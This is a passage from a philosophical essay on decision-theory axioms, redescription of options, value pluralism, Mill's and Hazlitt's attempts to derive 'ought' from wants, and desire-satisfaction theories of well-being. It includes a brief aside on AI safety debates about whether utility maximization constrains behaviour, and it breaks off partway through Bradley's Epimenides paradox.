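The axioms apply to options under some description, and a detailed enough description can remove any conflict. One defense of the people in Allais's example is that ending up with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain, because they would regret the choice. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, the two choices no longer contradict each other.

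Sometimes a redescription like this is obviously right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) uses Sen's example of a dinner guest who knows that the host will eat whatever he leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered a big apple and a small one, he takes the small one. His choices go in a circle only if we leave manners out of the description. To him, taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one differs from taking it and leaving an orange.

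In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He says it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. On his view, staying at home when the alternative is Rome is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. If he ranks the first option above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second option, his preferences are transitive.

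Broome then considers what follows if we may always distinguish an option by what the person turned down. Home-rather-than-Rome and home-rather-than-mountaineering would never appear in the same choice. Nobody could observe a cycle, because each option would occur in only one comparison. Transitivity would rule out no pattern of choices, so Piper's charge of vacuity would apply to decision theory after all.

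Mamou describes two remedies that Broome proposes. We could refuse to count two outcomes as different unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could let people draw whatever distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Under either remedy, Maurice's preferences would count as irrational if it is silly to care about looking cowardly. But both remedies require us to judge which preferences are reasonable. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) presents this as a problem for followers of Hume who think that no preference is irrational in itself but that some combinations are. Mises couldn't use either remedy, since he refused to judge anyone's ends.

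The philosopher James Dreier has suggested a less demanding remedy: ask Maurice. If he cares what the alternative was, the finer description is correct. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Mamou objects that the question might miss somebody like Mauricette, who makes the same choices for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so Rome is the option we need to describe in two ways. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but Mamou replies that people would then have to consider a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

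That might be a burden on Maurice, but it is less of a problem for anyone trying to find out what he wants. We already need evidence besides the choice to tell whether someone buys a banana to eat it or to paint it. If Maurice gladly stays at home whenever nobody knows about the mountaineering invitation, he probably does care about looking like a coward. If secrecy makes no difference, and he can't say what he dislikes about staying at home, we have reason to think the redescription only serves to rescue the theory.

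A more extreme redescription needs no story about cowardice. Let a history $h$ be a complete record of everything that happens to someone and everything he does. Take any rule of behavior, however strange, that fixes what to do at each point, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act in } h \text{ follows the rule,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Someone who follows the rule maximizes expected utility, because his history has utility 1 whatever happens by chance, and no history has a higher utility. The man who pays a penny each time he trades his way back to the same apple also maximizes expected utility, since we can assign 1 to the histories in which he keeps paying. The same is true of a rock, with a rule of doing nothing. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because a preference for histories in which one follows the rule satisfies all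 four axioms.

Writers on AI safety have debated this result because some of them expect advanced AI systems to maximize utility and hope to use this to predict what such systems will do. In the LessWrong forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, one contributor accepts that an agent could cycle through A, B and C forever and still be rational, since it may simply like that history of the world. Others reply that utility functions do exclude some behavior if we restrict which functions count. If utility can depend only on an outcome, such as how much money the agent has at the end, then an agent that prefers more money and knowingly pays to get back to where it started is not maximizing it. We could also require the function to be simple enough that attributing it to the agent is shorter than listing what the agent does. We would still have to exclude the function that gives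 everything the same utility, because any behavior maximizes it. The axioms don't imply these restrictions, although they seem sensible, so anyone who relies on them needs separate reasons to think that the agent's aims fit them.

### Whether a single ranking needs a single end

Hazlitt argues that ends must reduce to one because we choose between them. His argument relies on the case of a man who must decide between the course that would produce the most happiness and the course that would be most virtuous. Hazlitt says that to decide rationally, the man needs a "common basis of comparison", so he must value happiness as a means to virtue, virtue as a means to happiness, or both as means to something further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes the corresponding dispute about values between monists, who think there is one ultimate value, and pluralists,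 who think there are several that can't be reduced to one another.

Hazlitt leaves out the possibility that the man just cares about both and has a view about how much of one is worth how much of the other. The fruit buyer might give up two bananas for an apple, but not three. His preferences may satisfy every axiom, and the same ranking would fit a man who wants both fruits for his health and a man who likes the taste of each.

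The buyer's utility function describes how he weighs apples against bananas. Utility is not a third thing he gets by eating them, so it would not help Hazlitt to answer that utility is the buyer's common basis and therefore his one ultimate end. Similarly, a cooking contest judge who adds up marks for taste and appearance does not think that a dish should taste good in order to earn marks.

Hazlitt's worry has some basis, because people who have several ends and no settled way of combining them can form inconsistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a buyer who compares cars $A$ and $B$ by their speed, $B$ and $C$ by their safety, and $A$ and $C$ by their looks. He may well prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. To avoid this, he could decide how much each feature matters and apply the same weights in every comparison. He could do so without wanting speed, safety and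 beauty for the sake of some fourth thing.

Hazlitt's man could also put one end strictly first, always choosing the more virtuous course and considering happiness only when two courses are equally virtuous. His ranking would be complete and transitive, and it would have two ultimate ends, since he wants happiness for its own sake even though it never outweighs virtue. But it would break continuity, because no chance of happiness, however large, would make up for even a tiny risk of doing wrong. Similarly, a man who gave absolute priority to avoiding an innocent person's death could hardly drive to work, since driving carries a small risk of causing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a rule has strange consequences under risk, because very many acts carry some small chance of causing such a death.

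People also don't always have a single ranking. Suppose a student can't decide between a career in music and a career in law. If she found them equally good, another hundred dollars a year for lawyers ought to settle the matter, since law would then be slightly better than music. But she might well be just as undecided. If so, she didn't find the careers equally good, and she didn't prefer either of them. Completeness therefore fails for her, at least if a preference is a judgment.

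Some decision theorists represent a person like this with several utility functions instead of one. Music ranks higher on some of them and law on others, while law with the extra hundred dollars ranks above plain law on all of them. Under one common rule, she may choose any option unless another ranks at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. She may therefore choose either career, but she may not turn down the hundred dollars if she chooses law. This is a rational way to decide, and it doesn't require a common basis on which one career must beat or equal the other.

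Hazlitt might say that she will eventually have to pick a career, and that her choice will reveal which one she wanted more. On the choice reading, that is true by definition. But if she picked law by tossing a coin, we would learn nothing from her choice about whether she values music and law for the sake of a single end.

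## From what people want to what is good

Even if everyone ultimately seeks the satisfaction of his own wants, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. John Stuart Mill and Henry Hazlitt both tried to explain it.

### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), sets out to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain. The first half of his argument concludes that happiness is one of the things worth having:

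1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
2. In the same way, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people do desire it.
3. Each person desires his own happiness, so far as he believes he can attain it.
4. Therefore each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

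The second half tries to show that nothing else is desirable as an end:

5. People also desire such things as virtue, money, power and fame for their own sake.
6. But anyone who desires one of these for its own sake desires it as a part of his happiness.
7. So people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness.
8. Therefore happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

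Mill illustrates step 6 with money. He says money was originally no more desirable than any heap of glittering pebbles, but people associate it with the things it buys until they would rather have it than spend it. It has then become part of what they think of as happiness. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), objecting that coins cannot be part of pleasure. Mill probably meant that the pleasure of having the coins is a part, since he says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because they find it pleasant to be conscious of having it, or painful to be conscious of lacking it.

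That is the felt-satisfaction theory again, and it has trouble explaining why people provide for a time when they will feel nothing. Roderick Long (2005), in Mises Daily's *Economics and Its Ethical Assumptions*, imagines a man who can buy either life insurance for $100 or a $50 pill that will make him believe his family will do well after his death. If he wanted only the pleasure of believing it, he would buy the cheaper pill, but many people would presumably buy the insurance.

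Mill says that whether people desire anything besides happiness is a question of "fact and experience". But he also says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and that it is a "physical and metaphysical impossibility" to desire anything except to the degree that the idea of it is pleasant. If they are two names for one fact, we can establish step 7 without observing anyone, and no observation could count against it. Even then, an idea can be pleasant without being an idea of pleasure. The man who buys insurance may enjoy thinking of his family in comfort, but he is thinking of their comfort.

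### Whether being desired is evidence of being desirable

Moore's best-known objection is to the comparison in steps 1 and 2. "Visible" means able to be seen, so if people see a thing, it must be visible. But "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested, and people can desire things that are not worth desiring. Mill could not answer this objection by using "desirable" to mean "able to be desired", because he wanted to conclude that happiness alone is good, and people are able to desire all sorts of things, including their neighbors' ruin.

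Moore also accused Mill of thinking that "desirable" means "desired". *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an essay in the edition of Mill's collected works, rejects this charge. Mill no more says this than he says that "visible" means "seen"; he says that people's desires are evidence of what is desirable. He had warned in his first chapter that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, and offered instead "considerations" that might lead a reasonable person to accept or reject one. The philosophers D. D. Raphael and Everett Hall defended him on these grounds. But Moore had understood that Mill was not offering a strict proof, and thought that this particular consideration had no weight.

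The fact that people want something seems to be some evidence that it is good. Seeing an oasis is evidence that there is one, even though people also see mirages, because our eyes are right most of the time. To treat desires as evidence, we likewise need some reason to think that people usually want what is good. We have one for thirst, since people who want water generally need it. The desire for revenge or a fifth drink is much less reliable. Mill himself did not trust every desire. *Mill's Utilitarianism* points out that his essay "Nature" argues against treating what is natural as a guide to what ought to be, and that he thought we should get rid of many natural propensities.

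The essay also considers a version of the proof that relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody ought to desire something for its own sake if people can't, and our evidence that they can is that some of them do. If people desire only happiness for its own sake, we have no evidence that there is anything else they could be obliged to desire in that way.

This is a better argument, but it works by elimination, so it can show that the last remaining candidate is desirable only if we already know that something is. It also depends on step 7 to eliminate the rivals, so replacing "happiness" with "the satisfaction of wants", in the sense of fulfilment, would not repair it. A mathematical proof, revenge and a fifth drink would each fulfil somebody's want, so an argument that eliminates everything except the satisfaction of wants would eliminate none of them.

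Desires are probably not the only evidence of what is good. In *Human Nature and Goodness*, the American philosopher Brand Blanshard (1961) observes that any desire most newspaper readers have to understand modern physics would not outlast a short article. Yet if asked whether such understanding is good, they would almost certainly say yes. Blanshard thinks they would say this because they have enjoyed understanding other things. If he is right, their experience of understanding is evidence that it is good, even where they have no desire for more of it.

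### Moore's open question

Moore used a more general argument against every attempt to define "good". Suppose that "good" means "wanted". Then the question "I want this, but is it good?" would mean "I want this, but is it wanted?", which nobody who understood it could seriously ask. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is silly for the same reason. But a woman who wants revenge on her sister can seriously ask whether taking it would be good. Moore concluded that "good" and "wanted" differ in meaning.

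Moore believed that "good" names a simple quality that, like yellow, we cannot analyze, though we do not perceive it with our senses. In *Three Theories of Goodness*, Blanshard notes that several careful philosophers looked for this quality and could not find it, and that Moore later had doubts. Blanshard says that if the goodness of wisdom were the same simple quality as the goodness of a chocolate éclair, we could learn what is good about wisdom by eating an éclair. But the argument against "good means wanted" doesn't depend on this quality existing.

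One reply is that a correct analysis need not be obvious. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves for well over a century before anyone gave the modern definition of continuity. One of them could have seriously asked whether every curve that met that definition was continuous, even though the definition was right. So Moore's test shows only that "good means wanted" is not obviously true.

I think this reply succeeds against Moore's claim to have refuted every definition at once, but it does little to defend this one. Mathematicians accepted the definition of continuity partly because it gave the right answer for the curves they already understood. "Good means wanted" gives answers that many people reject. Once the woman has calmed down, she may say that she badly wanted revenge and that it would never have been a good thing. She is describing a case in which she thinks what she wanted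 wasn't good, rather than expressing puzzlement about a subtle analysis.

Another reply is that the definition makes no claim about what people already mean. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry says this about "value". In *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, Perry (1954) argues that the word has too many existing meanings and that the theorist's job is to find a "preferred meaning". Pointing out that people mean something else by the word is then no objection. Perry still sets limits on the choice, because nobody would listen to a man who used "value" to mean a purple cow. A good definition has to respect existing usage to some extent, use clear concepts and help to describe the facts. Brandt's reforming definitions have a similar purpose.

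This does protect the definition from Moore's objection, but it leaves open what people should do. If "good" is merely Perry's label for things that people want, the woman can agree that revenge is good and still ask whether she should take it. People care whether something is good because of what they ordinarily mean by the word. A philosopher who gives it a new meaning can't rely on the old one when he draws conclusions about what to do.

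### Perry and Lewis on value

Perry defines a thing as having value when anyone takes an interest in it. An interest, for him, is roughly any attitude for or against something, if the attitude leads the person to act because of what they expect. The value is positive when the attitude is for the thing and negative when it is against it.

Critics called Perry's definition circular. Most people would say that a drug is not good merely because an addict craves it, since the craving is bad. It seems, then, that a good thing must be the object of a *good* interest, which defines "good" in terms of itself. Perry answers that the drug is good in relation to the addict's craving, and the craving is bad in relation to other interests, such as health. Each statement applies the same definition to a different object, so there is no circle. Calling the drug both good and bad is not a contradiction either,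 because it can be good in relation to one interest and bad in relation to another. Nor does its value depend on who is judging. If I can see that the addict wants the drug, Perry's definition commits me to calling it good, however much I dislike it.

That makes it very easy for things to be good. To decide between them, Perry ranks them by how intense the interests in them are, which of them people prefer, and how many interests they satisfy. Blanshard objects by imagining two men, one who organizes his life around poetry and another who organizes his around push-pin, an old children's game. If their interests are equal in all three respects, Perry has to say that push-pin is as good as poetry. Blanshard expects most people to disagree, but a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who first made the comparison, would readily accept the conclusion.

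Another of Blanshard's cases is harder to dismiss. Animals suffered for millions of years before there were any people. Perry could say that their suffering was bad because they disliked it. Blanshard replies that we are more certain the suffering was bad than that the animals could think in the way Perry's definition of an interest requires.

David Lewis proposed a more demanding definition in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. He held that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what having it would be like. An addict who craves his drug but hates the craving desires the drug without valuing it.

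Lewis can therefore explain why the woman's question about revenge is open. She may want revenge without wanting to want it, or she may want to want it only because she has not properly imagined her sister's distress. Moore had considered the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire", and said that we could still ask whether it was good to desire to desire something. We can ask the same question about a person who meets Lewis's ideal conditions by imagining everything fully, and Lewis then has to reply that a correct analysis need not be obvious.

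Smith explains why theories of this kind are attractive. When someone judges that she ought to visit her sister, she seems to be expressing a belief, but we also expect her to have some motive to go. If motives require desires, and beliefs are separate from desires, the connection between her judgment and her motive is puzzling. It is less puzzling if her belief is that she would want to go under suitable conditions. Smith allows for exceptions, because exhausted or despairing people sometimes see that something is good but feel no inclination to do it.

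But if Lewis is right, the fact that people want something is at most a clue to its value. We would also need to know what they would want to want if they imagined it fully, and that might differ from person to person. A. C. Ewing, another Cambridge philosopher, defined the good as whatever it is fitting to favor, where favoring includes desiring. This is close to what Moore thought "desirable" meant, but we cannot tell which desires are fitting just by listing what people desire.

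### Hazlitt's "ought"

Hazlitt thought he could derive an "ought" from facts about what people want. Put together with his definition of happiness, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person's long-run happiness is, by definition, whatever he wants in the long run.
2. In his cool and rational moments, everyone seeks his own long-run happiness.
3. People have found over the centuries that certain rules best promote the long-run happiness of the individual and of society. We call these the moral rules.
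4. Therefore anyone who seeks his long-run happiness ought to follow the moral rules.

The first step is a tautology. The second restates it only if "long-run happiness" means whatever a person wants in the long run. A man might spend ten years calmly planning to kill the person who ruined his father, without caring what becomes of himself afterwards. Under that meaning he is seeking his long-run happiness, but the third step is false of him, because a rule against murder does not promote what he wants. If "long-run happiness" means a contented life over many years, the rule probably does promote it. But then the second step is false of him, since he is not seeking a contented life even in his coolest moments. Hazlitt's argument works only if the second and third steps are both true under the same meaning.

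Immanuel Kant anticipated part of this difficulty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he accepts that every finite rational being necessarily wants to be happy. But he says happiness is only a general name for people's subjective grounds of choice, so it does not fix any specific aim. Where people look for happiness depends on what pleases them, which differs from person to person and changes over a lifetime. We cannot work out what a monk or a banker should do just from knowing that both want to be happy.

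Hazlitt has a reasonable answer to Kant. In his 1972 preface he says that social cooperation is the great means of achieving "nearly all our individual ends", so we can treat cooperation itself as the moral goal. The monk and the banker both need their neighbors to keep the peace, whatever else they want. But this is a generalization from experience that Hazlitt could defend without the tautology, and "nearly" allows for exceptions such as the man who wants revenge.

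Even if the argument works, the "ought" in its conclusion is conditional. Smith describes an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. We tell a man who wants to go home that he should catch the noon train. If he stops wanting to go home shortly before noon, we have to withdraw what we said. Hazlitt's "ought" depends in the same way on a person's wanting long-run happiness. But when we say that a man shouldn't have been cruel, we don't usually take it back on learning that kindness would have served none of his desires.

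Foot's discussion also offers Hazlitt some support. She points out that the rules of etiquette are unconditional in this sense too. A person who receives a letter written in the third person should answer it in the third person, whether or not he wants to, but nobody thinks he is irrational if he doesn't. So even if moral rules apply to people regardless of their wants, Hazlitt's critics still have to explain why someone who doesn't care about those rules has a reason to obey them.

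Still, a conditional "ought" does not show that the want it depends on is worth satisfying. Kant observed in his *Groundwork* that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him may each suit their purpose perfectly. "If you want him dead, you ought to give him this dose" may be correct, but it gives nobody a reason to want him dead. To conclude that people ought to satisfy their wants, Hazlitt would have to add that those wants are worth satisfying.

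### Whether wants can be mistaken

Mises thought that nobody could establish or refute such a premise, because we can be wrong about means but never about ultimate ends. Long thinks that he ran together two doctrines:

- Explanatory value-subjectivism: to explain what someone does, we must appeal to that person's values rather than our own.
- Normative value-subjectivism: there are no objective values, so nobody's ultimate desires can be right or wrong.

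The normative doctrine does not follow from the explanatory one. If a man walks onto a bridge that is about to collapse, we can explain his action by his belief that the bridge is safe, even though that belief is false. Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics, classed fake cures and some other products as "imaginary goods" because they met no real human need. Mises objected that economists can explain the market for horoscopes without asking whether horoscopes are useful. That is true, but it leaves open whether the customers are wasting their money. Rothbard accepted the explanatory doctrine but rejected the normative one.

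Long offers a charitable explanation of why Mises held both. People can act only for ends they have, so it seems pointless to tell someone that he ought to pursue an end he doesn't care about. Long replies that this supports a weaker view, which philosophers call internalism, that nobody has a moral duty he has no motive to fulfil. People could still be mistaken about their duties even if every duty requires a corresponding motive.

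People might even be mistaken about ends. A pianist plays a particular note because it is part of the *Moonlight Sonata*. The note is a means to playing the sonata, but only as a part is a means to the whole. If she plays a note that is not in the score, she is wrong about what the sonata contains. Long says that philosophers in Aristotle's tradition think of mistaken ends in this way. A man who pursues fame for its own sake may be treating it as part of a good life when it isn't. Mises would deny that a good life has anything like a score, and he could be right, but he would need to argue for this. It isn't enough to say that people act on their own values.

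The economist Frank Knight raises a different objection to taking wants as final. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (Knight 1922), he criticizes treating wants as data, or fixed facts from which economists can reason. If wants are fixed, the only remaining question is how to satisfy as many of them as possible, and ethics becomes a kind of "glorified" economics. But people change their wants, often on purpose. According to Knight, the ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants" rather than the satisfaction of those he already has.

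Knight exaggerates, since a hungry man mainly wants his dinner, but people do sometimes want to change what they want. A woman who finds opera boring may take a class on it because she wants to love it. If satisfaction were all that mattered, Knight says, no want would be higher than another, and the best wants would be the smallest and easiest to satisfy. She would then do better to develop a taste for something cheaper and easier to find.

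An economist could answer that her wish to love opera is itself a want, and add it to the data. Knight accepts this logic. To criticize one end we need a standard, which must be another end, and a science can only take that end as given too. He concludes that criticizing values is not a science, and compares it to literary criticism, which depends on good judgment and has no rules.

Knight also quotes the philosopher James Tufts, who said that the only test of whether something is good is that good people choose it on reflection, and that the test of good people is that they choose the good. This is as circular as anything Robinson found in the theory of utility, and Knight admits that it is intellectually unsatisfying. But dropping the question of what is good would not help the woman in the opera class, who has to decide whether opera is worth learning to love while it still bores her.

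## Whether it is the best available account of a person's good

Defenders of the definition often answer the charge of circularity by asking for a better account of what is good for a person. They say the satisfaction of wants is the best account anybody has, even if it is circular. For example, Richard Carrier, an American historian who also writes about ethics, has recently defended satisfaction as the one thing that people desire for itself.

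A statement that fits every possible action does not compete with any account of a person's good. A hedonist can agree that people always act on some want, and add that getting what they want does them good only if they enjoy it. To compare accounts of a person's good, we need a claim that could be false. The usual candidate is the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which holds that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. In this theory, a want is normally said to be satisfied when the person gets what they wanted, whether or not they feel satisfied.

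### What "best" could mean

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, separates three questions about well-being: which things are good in themselves for a person, what makes them good for that person, and how well off the person is. Philosophers can agree about one of these and disagree about another. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance, and does. Desire-satisfaction theorists all think he is better off, and they may agree on how much. But some say the good thing for him is the dancing itself, and others say it is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden prefers the first answer, because dancing is what Ronnie cares about.

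Someone who calls a theory the best could therefore have several things in mind:

- It fits the judgments about particular lives that we still accept after thinking them over.
- It explains why some things are good for a person and others are not.
- It allows us to compare how well off a person would be in different lives.
- It helps people who have not yet decided what to pursue.

A bare list of good things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, might fit our judgments well but explain nothing. The claim that everyone acts to satisfy a want does not help us fit our judgments or explain them, because it is equally true of the happiest life and the most wretched one.

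### The theory and its appeal

In the simplest version, we add up the strengths of a person's fulfilled wants and subtract the strengths of the frustrated ones. If $s_i$ is the strength of want $i$, the person's well-being is

$$W = \sum_{\text{fulfilled}} s_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated}} s_i .$$

Satisfying a want counts toward a person's good only if she wants the thing for its own sake. If a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing, and then has to cancel her trip, the snow does her no good.

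The main argument for the theory is that nothing seems able to benefit a person who is completely indifferent to it. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that whatever is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. Friendship and knowledge are not clear exceptions. We tend to think they are good for everybody, but nearly everybody wants them. If a man had no interest in friends, it would not be obvious that having some would do him good.

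The theory also deals well with Thomas Nagel's example of a deceived businessman, which *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas, 2010) uses against hedonism. The man is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. But his wife is unfaithful, his children despise him, and his colleagues ridicule him behind his back. If he never finds out, a hedonist has to say the deception did him no harm. A desire-satisfaction theorist can say it harmed him greatly, because he wanted real love and respect and didn't get them.

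These arguments support a substantive claim. It makes sense to say that a man got everything he wanted and that it did him no good, so even the simplest version of the theory is not true by definition.

### Self-sacrifice

In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold argued that the theory makes it impossible for people to sacrifice themselves. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, and whose only real asset is a large life-insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself, making it look like an accident. His sons go to college and lead happy lives. Almost anyone would call this a sacrifice, but the theory seems to imply that it was not:

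1. A sacrifice is a voluntary and informed act that leaves a person worse off than he could have been.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the person most wants to do.
3. If the person is also well informed, then what he most wants is what is best for him.
4. Therefore no voluntary and informed act is a sacrifice.

Sen had earlier made a similar complaint, which he called "definitional egoism".

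Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that the third step belongs to only one form of the theory, in which the best life for a person is the one he now prefers. Heathwood defends a form that adds up the wants within each possible life, including those the person would have later. Suppose the father's want for his sons has a strength of 100, and everything else in a longer life would come to +300. If he dies, his total is 100. If he lives, it is 300 − 100 = 200. He would be better off living, but most of those later wants don't move him now, so he chooses to die.

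A critic might object that anyone who vividly understood that a longer life contained more fulfilment would prefer it. Heathwood answers by imagining an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury, enjoys it, and no longer minds that everyone else is miserable. In the other, everyone else flourishes while she toils and resents it, and she no longer cares how they are doing. She chooses the life of toil, even though she knows that her wants would be much better satisfied in the life of luxury.

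This answers Overvold's argument, but both of these people give up something in the future. Heathwood also considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She could leave at any moment and doesn't, which suggests that all evening she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than she wants to be at the disco. If so, she seems to get more fulfilment by staying. Heathwood replies that how well off Alice would have been at the disco depends on the wants she would have had there, such as wanting to hear the song that was playing and to go on dancing with her partner, not on the wants she had at the soup kitchen. If her wants would have been the same in both places, he thinks it is much less clear that she sacrifices anything.

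He is probably right about most real people like Alice. But his reply doesn't help anyone who hoped to derive the theory of well-being from the definition of action. The father did what he most wanted to do, though it was not best for him. So people can satisfy their strongest want, in the sense that makes the definition a tautology, while knowingly acting against their own good.

### Mistaken, adapted and implanted wants

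A thirsty man who wants to drink from a river may not know that the river is polluted. The most popular way to revise the simple theory for such cases is to count only informed wants, the ones he would have if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that the theory doesn't need this revision. He seems right to say that quenching his thirst is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness that follows will frustrate many of his other wants.

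The repair also creates problems. The philosopher James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him any now would do him no favor. Railton and others therefore ask what a fully informed Griffin would want for the actual, uninformed Griffin. Heathwood points out that this ideal adviser might find the actual Griffin pathetic and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Griffin, but then the theory defines Griffin's good as whatever someone who wanted his good would want for him. This version is true by definition, and it is circular in the same way that critics say Mises and Hazlitt are. Without the stipulation, the informed-want theory has content, but people often act on uninformed wants, so it cannot be true by definition that they always pursue their own good.

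Information is less help with wants that people have adapted to their circumstances. A woman whose family kept her out of school may have stopped wanting an education long ago. She may know what schooling is like and still not want it, and she may now have everything she wants. A defender of the simple theory can say that she is worse off than she could have been, because at school she would have acquired many new wants and fulfilled them. This is plausible, but it assumes that acquiring new wants is good for people if they can fulfil them.

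Derek Parfit's best-known objection to the theory targets that assumption. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but you will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will always give you plenty. If we just add up fulfilled wants, you should accept, but Parfit thinks few people would.

One response is to count only the wants that a person wants to have, or only wants about life as a whole. Either would exclude the addict's cravings, but it would also exclude all the wants of a dog or a baby, and most of those of an unreflective adult. Another response, which the political theorist Brian Barry suggested in 1989, is that we can favor fulfilling the wants people have without favoring giving them new ones. The philosopher Christoph Fehige's example of Kate supports this. If we paint the tree nearest to the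 Sydney Opera House red, and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red, we don't seem to have done her a favor.

It is hard to turn Barry's suggestion into a theory. Once Kate wishes the tree were red, it seems better for her that it is. If so, giving her the pill has improved her life after all. Fehige avoids this result by saying that a frustrated want makes a life worse and a fulfilled one merely avoids that harm. But then a life in which someone got everything she wanted would be no better for her than never having existed, and a single disappointment would make it worse than that. We could instead count only the wants a person has now. But a newborn has no wants about the coming decades, so an early death would do her almost no harm. It seems better to admit that new wants can benefit people, and to look for something wrong with the addict's wants in particular.

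Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, which could explain why the addict doesn't benefit from the drug. He is disposed to take it, but as Parfit describes the case, nothing about taking it appeals to him. If only attraction counts, the injections do him no good. We could also say that Alice benefits from her evening if she embraces the work, but not if she goes grudgingly. However, the account would no longer be true by definition, since people do many things voluntarily without being attracted to them. It also doesn't resolve Kate's case, because the pill might leave her thrilled by red trees and some of us would still doubt that giving it to her had benefited her.

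### Wants about strangers

In another of Parfit's examples, he meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing about it. On the simple theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. This is as hard to believe as the claim that Wiles's proof benefited Russell after his death. Heathwood defended the simple theory, but said in 2005 that he thought it was probably false because of cases like this one.

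Lukas accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. He says he would be better off if people in the 29th century flourished. He says the same about the number of atoms in the universe being prime or Napoleon's favorite color having been blue, supposing he wanted these things. He has reason to accept this, since the theory can explain the harm to the deceived businessman only if people's wants reach beyond their own experience. Any simple way of excluding the stranger's recovery threatens to exclude that harm too. For example, we could count a want's fulfillment or frustration only when the person is aware of it. That would exclude the stranger's recovery, but it would also imply that his wife's infidelity does the businessman no harm.

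Overvold proposed to count only wants about one's own life, meaning wants for things that can happen only while one exists. The stranger in Parfit's example could recover whether or not Parfit existed, so his recovery doesn't count. But the victory of a team that someone has followed passionately since childhood doesn't count either, and it is strange to say that the win did her no good. The restriction also includes too many wants. A man can do his duty only while he exists, so if he strongly wants to do it, doing it counts as good for him even if it ruins him.

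Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, thinks that philosophers have overlooked part of the structure of wants. They usually describe a want by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds the person for whose sake one has it, so that a want becomes a relation with four places,

$$D(A, x, s, t),$$

in which $A$ wants $x$ with strength $s$ for the sake of $t$. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The same man wants the same thing, perhaps equally strongly, but there is clearly a difference. Barrett's theory is that something is good for people to the extent that they want it for their own sake.

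This handles many of the cases. Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery did not benefit Parfit. A fan can want her team to win for her own sake, and parents often want their children to do well partly for the children's sake and partly for their own. The father in Overvold's example acted for his sons' sake, so he could make a real sacrifice.

Barrett's account of a person's good would be circular if wanting something for my own sake just meant wanting it because it is good for me. He replies that we can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would benefit him. A parent might say to a son who is thriving as a villain, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." If this is intelligible, the two attitudes are different. Barrett considers wanting something for someone's sake a basic psychological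 fact that needs no further analysis.

The reply seems to remove the strict circularity, but we may not always be able to tell for whose sake we want something without first deciding whom it would benefit. Suppose a retired teacher wants her old school to stay open. She may not know whether she wants this for her own sake, and if asked, she will probably consider what difference it would make to her own life. Barrett's theory then gives no independent way to find out whether the school's survival is good for her.

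If the ultimate end is defined as satisfying only wants about one's own life, or only wants held for one's own sake, it is no longer true by definition that people always pursue it, because they sometimes act on other wants. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, may do it entirely for his friends.

### Wanting to be badly off

Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, describes a man called Epimenides who has just two wants. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. The apple contributes −5 to his well-being, so there are two possibilities:

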